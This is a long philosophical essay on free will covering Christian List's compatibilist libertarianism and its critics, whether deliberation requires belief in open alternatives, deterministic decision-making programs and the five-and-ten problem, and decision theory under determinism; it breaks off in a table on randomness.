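This is a fair criticism of compatibilists who treat luck as a problem only for libertarians, but it doesn't help libertarians much. Compatibilists can accept that indeterminism makes Nora's control slightly imperfect, as an unsteady hand does, and hold that she still has enough. Some have suggested that libertarians could use their solutions, but Kearns and Mele (2014), in *Have Compatibilists Solved the Luck Problem for Libertarians?*, find the proposals of John Martin Fischer and Manuel Vargas inadequate for libertarian purposes. A solution that gives the undetermined agent only as much control as a determined one leaves libertarians without a reason to insist on indeterminism.

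Pereboom used to argue that indeterminism could never give an agent more control. He saw no more reason to hold Nora responsible when factors beyond her control leave her decision open than when they determine it, if she plays no greater role in producing it. Franklin persuaded him in 2016 to drop this argument. Pereboom accepts, as some other philosophers do, that an agent could be a basic cause of her actions even though earlier events determine her to cause them. He thinks she would not be responsible, because factors beyond her control determine her. If those factors no longer determined her but she kept her power to cause her actions, she may gain exactly the control she lacked. So on his view, indeterminism could give an agent more control, but only if she already has that power. He thinks that an agent who consists only of events and states would gain nothing from indeterminism that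 could settle her choice.

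## Can an agent have real alternatives if the physics is deterministic?

Libertarians need laws of nature that sometimes leave a choice like Nora's open. Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, thinks her alternatives don't depend on the laws of physics at all. He accepts that a free agent must be able to do more than one thing and that people often can, so he is a libertarian in one respect. But he also holds that they would have this ability even if physics were deterministic, and he calls his view *compatibilist libertarianism*. If he is right, no discovery about quantum mechanics could show that people never have a choice.

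### Four physical states and one state of mind

Suppose Nora lives in a deterministic world. At three o'clock she believes she ought to own up to her mistake, dreads the embarrassment, and has not yet decided. Call this state of mind D. This psychological description leaves out the position of each particle in her brain. Many arrangements of particles could go with D, just as many arrangements of molecules can give a room the same temperature. For simplicity, suppose four arrangements go with D.

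| Exact physical state at three o'clock | Nora's state of mind | What must follow by law |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | D | She owns up |
| P2 | D | She owns up |
| P3 | D | She keeps quiet |
| P4 | D | She keeps quiet |

She is in fact in P1, so every replay starts from P1 and she owns up each time. But if we restore only what D describes and her surroundings on an everyday scale, and allow any of the four physical states, she might own up or keep quiet.

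So whether "the same initial state" could have led to a different action depends on whether the phrase means P1 or D. Rollback incompatibilists mean P1. List argues that we should hold D fixed when we ask what a person can do. Holding D fixed keeps the person's wishes, beliefs and reasons as they were and varies only the physical detail beneath them, unlike the conditional reading of "could have done otherwise".

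He set out the conditions formally in 2014, and Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, restate them. A *history* gives the state of a system at every time, and the laws allow some histories and exclude others. List's model then has four parts:

- *Determinism:* if two lawful physical histories are the same up to some time, they are the same throughout.
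- *Access:* at a given time, one history is accessible from another if the two are the same up to that time.
- *Supervenience:* each physical state fixes exactly one agent-level state, so there is no difference in Nora's mind without a difference in the physical world.
- *Multiple realisability:* several physical states can fix the same agent-level state.

Given determinism and the access condition, the only physical history accessible to Nora is her own. List turns each physical history into an agent-level history by replacing every physical state with the agent-level state it fixes. An agent-level state describes people and their surroundings in the terms of our best theory of human action. Two physical histories that differ at every moment can become agent-level histories that are the same until three o'clock and then diverge. Under the access condition, both agent-level histories are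 accessible. They are *agent-level possibilities*, which List calls "agential."

The example therefore needs more than four suitable states at three o'clock. Nora's whole mental past must be the same in all four cases, while the physical pasts differ in ways too small to have affected anything she thought or did. Those differences must then determine whether she owns up. This is conceivable, since a tiny difference could matter most when someone is nearly undecided, but whether human brains work this way is an empirical question.

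The two levels can also differ in the opposite way. Suppose physics doesn't determine whether an atom in Nora's brain decays, but she owns up either way. Then two futures are physically possible, but she has only one course of action. List concludes that indeterminism in physics is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to have alternatives.

Critics such as Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, agree that an indeterministic higher level can depend on a deterministic lower one. But Wright disputes whether these higher-level possibilities are the ones that matter for free will.

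### The argument from the human sciences

A description can be indeterministic just because it leaves something out. "Somebody tossed a coin" doesn't fix whether the coin landed heads, but a fuller description that included the speed and spin of the toss might. List therefore has to explain why D is more than a description that omits the deciding fact.

List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, argues that the sciences of human behaviour cannot explain what people do without treating them as agents, and that treating them as agents presupposes that they have alternatives. For example, asking why someone voted for one party *rather than* another makes sense only if both votes were possible.

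In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List imagines that one taxi driver takes him to Victoria Station at his request and, the next day, another takes him to King's Cross. It would be extremely hard to say in purely physical terms what the two journeys have in common, but easy to say that each driver understood where he wanted to go and intended to take him there. List adds a principle that he draws from W. V. Quine and Arthur Fine: we are provisionally entitled to think something real if our best explanations require it and it is compatible with the rest of science. Unemployment, for example, is not part of physics, but it is real because economists and sociologists need it in their explanations. List says that people's alternatives are real for the same reason. He admits that if our best theories of human psychology became deterministic, they would refute free will as he understands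 it.

The argument doesn't show that an agent who has options also has an open future. In *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, Kokko (2023) points out that models of decision-making usually contain a set of options and a rule for choosing among them, and that the rule may fully determine the choice. An economist may list two loaves of bread as a shopper's options and predict that she will buy the cheaper one. The model doesn't imply that she might have bought the more expensive one with the same beliefs and preferences.

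List does consider a related challenge from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, who asked whether the options in these theories might exist only in the agent's mind. List replies that decision theorists distinguish the options a person has from the smaller "consideration set" she pays attention to, so they must think that some options exist whether or not she has them in mind. This is a good answer to Rosen, but it doesn't show that the agent's state of mind could have led her to take each option. A loaf that the shopper overlooked was on the shelf and within her budget, whether or not her state of mind could have led her to buy it. The sciences may require that Nora has two options without requiring that D could lead to either.

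### List's response to Steward

List agrees with Steward that agents settle matters that were open until they acted. He complains that compatibilists who drop this requirement weaken the idea of agency. He thinks the choice between calling what she describes "agency" or "free agency" is largely a matter of terminology.

He rejects her conclusion that agency needs indeterministic physics. He objects that even if she were right about the physics, a random brain event that made someone choose coffee over tea would not obviously give that person control. In his view, the openness agency requires is at the level of the agent, and Nora has that at three o'clock because D is compatible with both actions.

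Steward could reply that P1 had already guaranteed that Nora would own up, so Nora had nothing left to settle in Steward's strong sense of the word. To resist this, List has to say that the exact physical state is irrelevant to whether a matter is open for an agent, and his critics ask what justifies that claim.

### Does List give up the fixed past?

Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, argue that List abandons either the fixed past or the fixity of the laws without saying so. Nora's state of mind depends on her physical state, so P1 and the laws fix both where her particles go and whether she owns up. If we hold the whole physical past and the laws fixed, she has only one future at any level of description. List finds two only by holding fewer facts fixed.

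They compare this with a video game in which several strings of code can produce the same situation on the screen. The player thinks the game could go either of two ways from here, but the code that is running leads to only one of them. The other would have required a different string. They say a player who discovered this would rightly conclude that there had been no real alternative.

List replies to a similar worry, that agent-level openness merely reflects our ignorance of the physical state. He says the definition of agent-level indeterminism properly mentions only agent-level states, so a fact about P1 cannot contradict it. This defends the definition, but Cyr and Gilley ask whether indeterminism defined this way amounts to being able to do otherwise.

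He also argues that there may be no most fundamental level. He and Marcus Pivato showed that a world could have infinitely many levels, with determinism at even-numbered levels and indeterminism at odd-numbered ones. But the objection doesn't require a bottom level, because such a world would still have a deterministic level below Nora's, and the state of that level would fix what she did.

Wright also reports a reply by List to the Consequence Argument itself. List thinks the argument makes a category mistake when it says that nobody has a choice about the physical past, because "having a choice" belongs to the language of agency and descriptions of particles do not. Cyr and Gilley answer that it makes sense to ask whether anyone has a choice about there being an electron in a particle collider, since someone may have put it there by pressing a button. People also choose to bring about more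 ordinary physical facts, such as the existence of I-beams, bombs and medicines, so List's reply seems to fail.

Sekatskaya and Gebharter go further and call List's original position inconsistent. They use Gebharter's 2020 argument that the agent's apparent possibilities "collapse" into one because the physical past determines the physical state underlying them. "Inconsistent" is too strong, since List's definitions of the two kinds of access contain no contradiction. The conflict is between agent-level alternatives and the claim to have kept the *whole* past fixed.

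Their remedy is for List to give up that claim openly and adopt *Supervenient Fixity*. On this principle, nobody can do something if the laws or the agent-level past would have been different had they done it, but the physical details underlying that past may vary. Nora can then keep quiet at three o'clock, because there is a lawful history in which she has had exactly the same thoughts, wishes and surroundings, is in P3, and then keeps quiet.

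They conclude that this makes List's view a form of classical compatibilism, though an unusually strict one. Most classical compatibilists count some histories as open to an agent even if her desires are different in them. Supervenient Fixity allows only histories in which all of her psychology up to the choice is the same as it actually was.

Relaxing the fixed past would be sensible for List. He could no longer claim to have given incompatibilists everything they asked for, but he could still offer alternatives with the same laws and the same reasons. He would have to accept, as Loewer's defence of compatibilism does, that if Nora had kept quiet, some particles would have been in slightly different places long before she was born. He would still need an argument that these details don't limit what she can do. Cyr and Gilley say that such an argument for relaxing the fixed past would move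 the debate forward.

Someone who accepts List's levels but wants real replays to vary could instead allow indeterminism at both levels. In *A nonreductive physicalist libertarian free will*, Moore (2023) defends a libertarian view on which every action has both a mental cause and a complete physical cause, but the physical cause may not determine its effect. He thinks such causes plausibly operate in the brain, for example when a neuron releases a chemical signal. In the table, P1 itself could then have two entries. This keeps the past fixed, but it makes freedom depend again on whether physics is indeterministic.

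### What happens when we know the physical detail?

Wright tries to show that ordinary judgements about what people can do are sensitive to physical facts. Suppose you live in London and think on Friday night that you could visit a friend in Manchester on Saturday. You have the money and the time, but you stay at home. If determinism is true, he argues, the atoms of your body could not have been anywhere but London on Saturday, so your body could not have been in Manchester and you could not have gone there.

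List would object to the step from atoms to body, because it moves from physical possibility to possibility in everyday terms. Wright defends the step with the example of a machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surrounding surface. The machine is deterministic, but small unseen variations make the results differ, so in everyday terms each firing could produce either light. If a detector measured an atom just after release and showed that it was going to pass through the slit, we would stop saying that the green light could come on this time. Wright thinks we should treat a person the same way if we somehow learned where all their atoms were going.

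The example is convincing about lights. But a light has no abilities, so "the green light could come on" means only that it might, whereas "Nora could keep quiet" can mean that she is able to. Learning that someone won't do something doesn't always show that she is unable to do it. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, makes this point about his own habits: friends can predict that he will order a drink without alcohol, but he still chooses it. But List explains ability as the possibility of different histories and rejects conditional and dispositional accounts, which makes it hard for him to say that Nora remains able to keep quiet once we have ruled out every history in which she does.

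Wright also objects that List changes the subject. The traditional problem is whether we have the kind of control that justifies praise and blame. Economists and psychologists want to explain what people do, and the options in their theories need only be real enough for that purpose. An anthropologist may have to mention gods to explain an ancient ritual, but that doesn't show that the worshippers were right to perform it. Similarly, a theory could explain our practice of blaming one another without showing that anybody deserves blame.

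In correspondence with Wright, List answered that responsibility, like agency, belongs to the level of agents, so we should check whether its conditions hold at that level. Wright agrees about the level but says that responsibility might still require an ability that determinism excludes, and nothing in List's argument rules this out. The criticism is fair, but it shows only that blame might require an open *physical* future. Incompatibilists still need to give a reason to think that it does.

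### Endorsing one of the options

If D could have led to either action, as List claims, the chance objection applies to him as it does to other libertarians, because Nora's thoughts and reasons are the same whether she owns up or keeps quiet. Mele pressed this point in 2020, arguing that whether List's agent does what she has most reason to do depends on physical detail she doesn't control.

List answers that having several options is not the same as being a randomising device. With Wlodek Rabinowicz, he argued in 2014 that an agent can *endorse* one of several open options, so that it stands out from the rest. On List's account, Nora controls her choice to own up if three things are true:

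- she intentionally endorses owning up and chooses on that basis;
- she could have kept quiet, even if she would not have endorsed doing so;
- her intention makes the difference, so that in the most similar situations she owns up if she has it and does not if she lacks it.

List and Rabinowicz use the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly told the assembly at Worms in 1521 that he could do no other than stand by his criticisms of the Church. They think Luther was able to recant, but could not endorse doing so because it would have gone against his values.

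Kokko asks what happens when we include the endorsement, and the reasons for it, in the description of the agent. If Luther could still have recanted, he was lucky that he did what he endorsed, which doesn't seem to be what he was telling the assembly. If his endorsement ruled out recanting, his psychology determined what he did, and List says that determinism *at the level of agents* excludes free will.

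I think this is the most damaging objection to List, and Nora's table shows why. Suppose that at three o'clock her reasons already lead her to endorse owning up. She endorses it in all four physical states, but in P3 and P4 she keeps quiet. If she is actually in P1, she meets List's three conditions, yet nothing in her mind explains why she is in P1 rather than P3. If instead she endorses an option only as she decides, which option she endorses also depends on her exact physical state.

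Kokko proposes to keep the set of options open and let the agent's reasons determine which one she takes. This gives her control, and Kokko, who opposes libertarianism, welcomes the result. But all four rows of the table would then end in the same action, at least when her reasons favour one option. List's view would lose the branching histories that distinguish it from ordinary compatibilism.

Sekatskaya and Gebharter offer a partial defence. In their example, an agent at a banquet deliberates between tea and coffee, and the physical state underlying her deliberation could lead to tea, coffee or vodka. She would have reasons for tea or coffee, so they say she has *rational control* over either. She would take the vodka only through something like her hand moving against her will, and taking it would not be free. This limits free choices to cases in which a person is torn, as in the theories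 of Kane and Balaguer, but it deals with Luther's problem, because no outcome he rejected would count as a free choice.

They also claim that Supervenient Fixity gives the agent *causal control*, since a difference within her, in the physical detail of her deliberation, makes the difference between tea and coffee. Calling this control seems generous, because the device in Clara's head also makes a difference within her, and nobody thinks it gives her power over her bet. They concede that nothing about the agent's psychology settles beforehand which option she will take, and accept this as a drawback of any view on which the same reasons could lead to either.

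List's view therefore has two drawbacks. It lets the choice vary while the reasons stay the same, which traditional compatibilists avoid, and it must relax the fixed past, which other libertarians avoid. In return, the freedom he describes doesn't depend on what physicists discover.

### List on AI systems

This account does not require a brain, and List has applied it to machines in a paper first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025. He proposes that an AI system has free will if it has *intentional agency*, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires; *alternative possibilities* to choose from; and *causal control*, meaning that those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

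List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we explain it better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. The underlying algorithm can be deterministic, because the alternatives that matter are at the level of beliefs, goals and options. He also denies that unpredictability is a sign of free will.

List's test excludes some machines. We can describe a chess computer as a function that assigns one next position to each position on the board, and this works just as well as saying that it chooses among moves, as it seems to do. We can also explain why a thermostat turns on the heating without attributing beliefs about the temperature to it. List would ascribe free will only where explanations in terms of choice do better than these simpler ones. He thinks this may be true of systems so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible.

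That criterion is hard to reconcile with his claim that agent-level openness is not a product of our ignorance. Whether an explanation is feasible depends partly on our tools, and a system should not lose its free will because engineers have built a better debugger. List can answer this objection, because he suggests treating explanatory success as evidence of a capacity and not as the capacity itself, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. But then the evidence could mislead us, and we would still need to know what having alternatives consists in.

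On List's account, moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. He thinks other animals probably lack this capacity even if they have free will. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology, argues that List has described only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without human intervention. Strong free will, it argues, would also require the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values, which takes conscious experience and emotions such as guilt. It warns that without this stricter requirement, companies could escape blame by saying that the system decided.

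List's distinction partly answers the warning, since a company could not pass moral responsibility to a system merely because the system had free will in his sense. The critique also wrongly presents him as denying that higher-level states are causes, when his third condition requires that they be. Its better point is that a developer chose the system's goals. Kane would say that such a system is not the ultimate source of what it does. But people don't choose their first goals either, so a theory that excludes machines for this reason has to explain how a child comes to qualify.

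### A program whose every run repeats

We can't replay a person's decision from the same past, but engineers can come close to doing this with software. Suppose a program with no source of randomness handles refund requests for a shop. If an engineer saves the program's exact internal state and restores it with the same inputs, the program makes the same decision every time.

According to rollback incompatibilism, such a program never acts freely, provided that the rest of the world could not have interfered with it either. On Steward's stronger view, it does not act at all. List would regard the repeated runs as irrelevant, because they all start from the program's counterpart of P1. He would ask about the program's state described in the way D describes Nora's, for example as believing that a customer is probably honest, wanting to prevent fraud, and choosing between a refund and a refusal.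 Many exact internal states might fit that description, and some might lead to a refund and others to a refusal. If we also needed such descriptions to explain what the program does, it could meet List's conditions even though every run has the same result.

Connecting the program to a truly random source would make its replays vary, so it would meet the bare replay condition. But it would gain no control, and by List's test it would be no closer to having free will.

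But the engineer can look for the variation that List requires by starting the program from many internal states that fit the same description. Suppose she finds that, with the same beliefs and goals, it pays one customer and refuses another because one of them began the message with "Hello". She would probably report this as a fault. If the program is an agent, it has alternatives here because its action depends on a detail it has no reason to care about. The same may be true of Nora if P1 and P3 differ by only a few particles.

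## Does deciding require open alternatives, or only the thought of them?

The engineer knows what the refund program will do because she has watched an identical run, but Nora can't watch a replay of her own decision. While she wonders whether to own up, she assumes she could own up or not. Some philosophers think she has to assume this, because nobody can try to decide without believing that more than one option is open. If so, people who deny that they ever have alternatives contradict themselves whenever they decide anything.

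### The locked door

In 1785 Immanuel Kant wrote that a rational being can act only "under the idea of freedom". Dana Nelkin discusses the remark in her 2011 book *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility*, which is quoted on the website Information Philosopher. According to Pereboom's *Kant on Free Will* (2026), Kant held that earlier conditions determine every human action as it appears to us, so that someone who knew enough could predict it. But he denied that those conditions fully explain a free action.

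In the 1960s the American philosopher Richard Taylor argued that anyone who deliberates must regard his choice as undetermined. Kapitan (1986) describes the argument in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*. According to Taylor, a person who deliberates must think it is up to him what he will do, and he could not think so if he believed that conditions beyond his control would produce his choice.

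Van Inwagen supports a similar claim with a thought experiment in *The Powers of Rational Beings* (2009). You are in a room with only one door, thinking about whether to leave, when you hear a click that may have been the lock. Van Inwagen thinks you can no longer try to decide whether to leave. You can still decide whether to try the handle, or what to do if the door turns out to be unlocked, but those are different questions. He infers that nobody can try to decide between two acts without believing that both are possible for them. In 1983 he had concluded that people who reject free will condemn themselves to "perpetual logical inconsistency".

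*Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* denies even the premise that deliberating about an act requires believing that one can do it. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, points out that a man on his way to work could sensibly choose one of two streets without believing that it is passable. He need only assume that it is and have no reason to think otherwise. On this view, deliberation requires only that one not believe the options are unavailable.

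The click also shows less about determinism than Taylor needs. When you hear it, you doubt whether you would get out if you tried. A determinist in a room with an unlocked door has no such doubt. She could infer "nothing has determined whether I leave" from "I am able to leave" only if she also believed that determinism takes away abilities, which compatibilists deny. Chevarie-Cossette therefore thinks the interesting question concerns *leeway sceptics*, people who believe that they never have real alternatives.

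Kapitan identifies an error in another argument for Taylor's conclusion. Plausibly, nobody can deliberate about an act while believing that something has already determined them to do it. But someone can lack that belief without believing that the act is undetermined, for example because they have never thought about the matter.

### Ignorance and efficacy

Kapitan imagines a hiker at a fork in a path who believes that he would go left if he chose to and right if he chose to. When a companion asks whether anything will cause him to choose one path, he replies that he isn't aware of any such thing and that, as far as he can tell, the choice is up to him. Kapitan thinks deciding requires only that the hiker believe his choice will be effective and that his other beliefs leave open which way he will go. A determinist can meet both conditions.

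Van Inwagen showed that not knowing what you will do would not be enough for deliberation. In his example, you are in a room with two doors and know that one is locked, but not which. You don't know which door you will leave by, but as Nelkin remarks, it seems you can deliberate only about which handle to try. A leeway sceptic thinks that every choice is like this, with all the doors but one locked, so Nelkin and Pereboom have to explain how the sceptic differs from the person in the room.

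They appeal to the belief that deliberation makes a difference. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, defends Pereboom's version, which has two conditions. In simplified form, they are:

- *Openness:* for each option, the deliberator is not certain that she will take it or that she won't, and she doesn't believe that anything she treats as settled rules it out.
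- *Efficacy:* she believes that if she judged one option best after deliberating, she would normally take it on that basis, and the same for each of the others.

The person in the room fails the efficacy condition, because one of the doors would stay shut even if she decided to leave by it. Nora meets both conditions even if she is a determinist. She may be sure that the past has ruled out one of her options, but she doesn't know which, and she expects to do whatever she concludes is best.

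Caruso also offers his own morning as proof that a determinist can deliberate rationally. He thought about the weather and his appointments and chose his clothes, believing throughout that causes beyond his control determined his actions. Van Inwagen suspects that people who say such things misdescribe their own beliefs, or believe one thing in theory and another in practice. Caruso is right that the first suspicion assumes what is in dispute. But his example shows only that he deliberated, and the two conditions are needed to show that he did so without inconsistency.

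Chevarie-Cossette thinks that some irrationality remains. His example is Skye, a leeway sceptic who must choose between a run and a swim and believes that she cannot do one of them. When she decides to run, she soon expects to run and so concludes that she can. But for a moment she has decided to do something that, for all she believes, may well be impossible. This can last for weeks if, say, she decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects that she won't go. As a sceptic, she must then suspect that she *can't* go, and it is odd to plan to do something one probably can't do.

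That sounds odd because a plan to do what one can't do is usually useless. If a cinema isn't showing a film, deciding to see it won't get anyone in. Skye's plan is different, because she would run if she decided to. A plan therefore requires only "can" on the conditional reading. Chevarie-Cossette anticipates this and replies that if "can" has a conditional meaning, leeway scepticism is simply false. But Skye can accept that she would run if she chose to. She denies only that she could do either with everything just as it is, and her plans don't depend on that ability.

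Two other critics think the efficacy condition is too permissive. Cohen's counterexample, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, is a person who believes that deterministic manipulation will cause whatever she does. She can apparently meet Pereboom's conditions, but Cohen thinks she can't deliberate rationally, and he finds no relevant difference between her and an ordinary determinist. Widerker, in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, likewise argues that Pereboom has not explained why deliberation is rational in some cases and not in others. Caruso accepts that the person in Cohen's example can deliberate rationally. This seems right. If Nora learned that a neurosurgeon had arranged her reasoning, she would have grounds to distrust it, but she would still have to work out whether to tell her client.

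### If we need the belief and it is false

Even if the critics are right that nobody can deliberate without believing in open alternatives, that belief might be false. Van Inwagen, who holds it, admits this. A person who never tried to decide anything would starve in the wild, so evolution would give us the belief even if it were false or self-contradictory. Our holding it is therefore no evidence that it is true. Van Inwagen holds it anyway, because he can't give it up and finds it quite implausible that it is an illusion.

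Nelkin has tried to argue from the necessity of our sense of freedom to its truth. She thinks we have this sense because we weigh reasons, so any being that weighs reasons would have it too. Optical illusions, by contrast, depend on our particular eyes and brains, and another species might escape them. In her dissertation, *Rational Deliberation and the Sense of Freedom* (1995), she defended the Kantian idea that reason itself cannot be the source of an illusion, and so that rational deliberators are free.

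The contrast with optical illusions is good but doesn't establish the conclusion, because a false assumption can be part of an efficient way of reasoning, and every efficient reasoner may then share it. Hector-Neri Castañeda thought that if we must presuppose a falsehood in order to act at all, "the universe is ugly". Our situation would be less ugly if we could say what the assumption is for, and the easiest way to find out is to think about how to build something that makes decisions.

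### A machine that considers what it will not do

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz designs a robot whose left arm usually rises when it sends a current down its red wire. If the robot is beside a wall, the same current presses the arm against the wall instead. The robot can't always tell which will happen, so "raise my left arm" is a poor description of its option. Schwarz instead gives it a set of bare commands, X1, X2, and so on, along with beliefs about what each tends to cause in different conditions. The robot chooses the command with the best expected results.

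Schwarz would store nothing in the robot about what might cause it to choose a command. Otherwise it might choose X2 because X2 would be a sign of a pleasant past. So the robot represents its options as if they came from outside the causal order and were always available. We ignore such signs too. In another of Schwarz's examples, Jack can take the bus to town for £2 or hire a limousine with a driver for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, so hiring it would be a sign of wealth, but that is no reason to hire it. Schwarz thinks we represent our options much as the robot does, and that this is why we seem committed to a libertarian picture of ourselves. He agrees with Steward about the commitment, but unlike her he has "no hope that it is true".

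For example, a customer tells the refund program that a £40 kettle arrived broken. The program estimates an 80 percent chance that this is true, lists three options, and predicts what each would cost.

| Option | What would follow, according to the program | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | The shop pays £40, whether or not the claim is true | £40 |
| Refuse | An 80 percent chance of losing an honest customer who would have brought in £100 | £80 |
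| Ask for a photograph | £2 of staff time, and an 80 percent chance of paying £40 | £34 |

The program asks for a photograph in every replay, so the refund and refusal described in its other two rows never happen. It still has to fill in those rows, because it can't identify the cheapest action until it has compared all three. Its options are descriptions of what would follow if it took each action, and it needs several of them to arrive at the one action it is bound to take.

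Gary Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* describes people as machines of this general kind. Drescher, a computer scientist, argues that choices can occur in a deterministic universe without any exception to its laws. He accepts the surprising consequence that he can have a choice about something his action cannot cause, such as whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to his raising his hand now. If he raises it, the universe was in such a state, and if he doesn't, it wasn't.

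Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, gives a similar account of the word "could". He worried that people would say a machine cannot make choices because it could not have done anything else. His example is "I could have decided not to rescue that toddler from the burning orphanage". *Seq rerun possibility and couldness*, a later summary, explains that this "could" comes from a decision procedure that labels some outcomes as reachable. An outcome is reachable if some series of actions would lead to it, whether or not the person would ever want to take them. Yudkowsky says that choosing does not require a different choice to have been physically possible.

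One commenter on the post objected that a deterministic deliberator is like a child who believes he is playing a video game that is playing itself. Another replied that the child's button presses don't affect the screen, whereas a person's deliberation usually moves their body. A third objected that, by the same reasoning, Mars could be anywhere in its orbit, meaning that it would be elsewhere if it were different. This objection is stronger, but Mars doesn't compare places before moving to one of them. Mars would need a different force acting on it to be elsewhere, while the program would have refunded the money if its comparison had come out differently.

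The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a decision procedure might never list some of the things we say a person could do, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. So "could" can't mean only "appears in the list". A better definition is that a person could do whatever she would bring about by selecting it, even if she never thought of selecting it.

With that correction, Yudkowsky's "could" is a version of the conditional reading, with the same limits. It explains why a determined chooser must think about several actions, but it doesn't show that the same past and laws allow more than one future. It also differs from List's agent-level possibility, because the program's beliefs and goals may lead to only one action no matter how its physical details vary.

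### When the chooser can work out its own choice

This works as long as the chooser doesn't know what it will do. But a program that could read its own code might be able to prove what it will do before it has finished deciding. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the *five-and-ten problem* to show what can go wrong.

A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it gets the value of the bill it takes. It has its own source code and that of its surroundings. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This procedure can go wrong because of the statement K, which is "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

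1. Suppose the program finds a proof of K. Its code then makes it take the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of K is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false, so the second half of K is true as well.
4. So if K is provable, K is true, and the program can establish this by studying its own code.
5. According to a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if K is provable, then K is true" can also prove K.

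So if the program searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5. It makes no logical mistake. K is true, but only because the program never takes the $10, so K is no guide to what would happen if it did.

The problem goes beyond ignorance of physics. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* considers an agent that knows its code will return one action and wonders what would have happened if it had returned another. Because the code's output is a fixed computation, the agent has to imagine a logically incoherent world, as if it were asking what would follow if 7 were even. One could instead treat the action as coming from outside, as Schwarz's robot does. But *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* points out that an accurate description of the world would include the transistors that produce the action, and it isn't obvious how to separate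 the action from them.

Researchers have proposed a rule that makes the program do anything it proves it will not do. If its reasoning is reliable, it can then never prove in advance that it won't take the $10, so the argument above fails at its first step. This gives new support to the openness condition, which Nelkin and Pereboom state as the requirement that a deliberator not be certain what she will do. Without some protection against knowing its own choice too early, the program may have no sensible answer to "what would follow if I did this?", so for the program the condition concerns more than what counts as rational.

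### Betting on the past

Decision theorists face a version of the same problem. According to *causal decision theory*, people should choose the option they expect to have the best effects. In its classic version, they compare what would happen if they chose each option. But as McNamara (2024) notes in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, the standard theory of statements about what would happen implies that, if the laws are deterministic, any different choice would mean that a law was broken or that the distant past was different. Both possibilities cause problems for causal decision theory.

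On Lewis's account, if someone determined to act one way had acted otherwise, a law would have been broken. Schwarz, adapting an argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, imagines Jocasta, who is 99 percent sure that the world obeys certain deterministic laws. Somebody asks her whether it does, and she cares only about telling the truth. If the laws hold and she is determined to say "yes", then one of the laws would have been broken if she had said "no", and "no" would have been true. If the laws don't hold, "no" is true anyway. So the theory seems to tell her that "no" is certain to be right, and that she should deny what she is almost sure of.

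Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* gives another case involving the past. In it, you are sure that determinism is true, and you must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You cannot affect the past now, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so causal decision theory recommends Bet 1. But if you take Bet 1, the past did not cause you to take Bet 2, so P is false and you lose $1, as you could have known beforehand. If you take Bet 2, P is true and you win $1. *Evidential decision theory*, which advises people to choose the option that would be the best news, correctly recommends Bet 2.

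The main reply is that two of the outcomes in the table are impossible. Nobody can take Bet 1 in a world whose past caused them to take Bet 2, so the $10 prize should not count in favour of Bet 1. Some philosophers have revised causal decision theory accordingly. They still hold fixed the facts that a choice can't affect, but for each option they consider only the ways those facts could be that are compatible with taking it. Bet 1 then loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1.

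This gives the right answer in Ahmed's case, and ignoring impossible prizes is hardly an arbitrary rule. But it brings the theory closer to its evidential rival for anyone certain of determinism. The theory was attractive because it ruled out choosing an act for what it would reveal about the past, and the revised version allows this here.

Another reply is that a person who is certain of determinism has only one option and so isn't facing a decision. Even if incompatibilists are right about that, she still has to work out what to say when offered the bets, and Bet 2 is plainly the better answer. Her case supports Kapitan's side of the argument about deliberation, because she can use the table to decide without believing that the same past could have led to either bet.

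### What is randomness good for?

None of these choosers needs a source of chance. But an agent can have reasons to want one, and a libertarian might hope to find in those reasons something a determined agent lacks.

The most obvious use of randomness is breaking ties. If two options are equally good, a program that searched for the better one might never stop. A fixed rule such as "take the first on the list" solves this, but it fails when two agents follow the same rule. Two people who meet in a corridor and both step towards the same wall, then both towards the opposite one, will stay stuck until one does something different. If each picks a side by tossing a coin, they will soon get past each other. Schwarz suggests that randomness could also help with learning. A new robot could try out commands at random to find out what they do.

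An agent may also want to avoid being predicted. In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins £1 from the second if the coins match, and the second wins £1 from the first if they differ. If the second player shows heads 60 percent of the time, the first can always show heads and win an average of 20p a round. Only a player who shows each side half the time, in no detectable order, cannot be exploited this way.

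A computer can produce such an order without any real randomness. A *pseudo-random* generator starts from a number called a seed and calculates a long sequence of digits that looks patternless. The same seed always gives the same sequence. How safe this is depends on what the opponent knows.

| What the opponent knows | Player with a simple pattern | Pseudo-random player | Truly random player |
|---|---|---|---|
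| The earlier moves only | Loses once the opponent spots the pattern | Breaks even | Breaks even |
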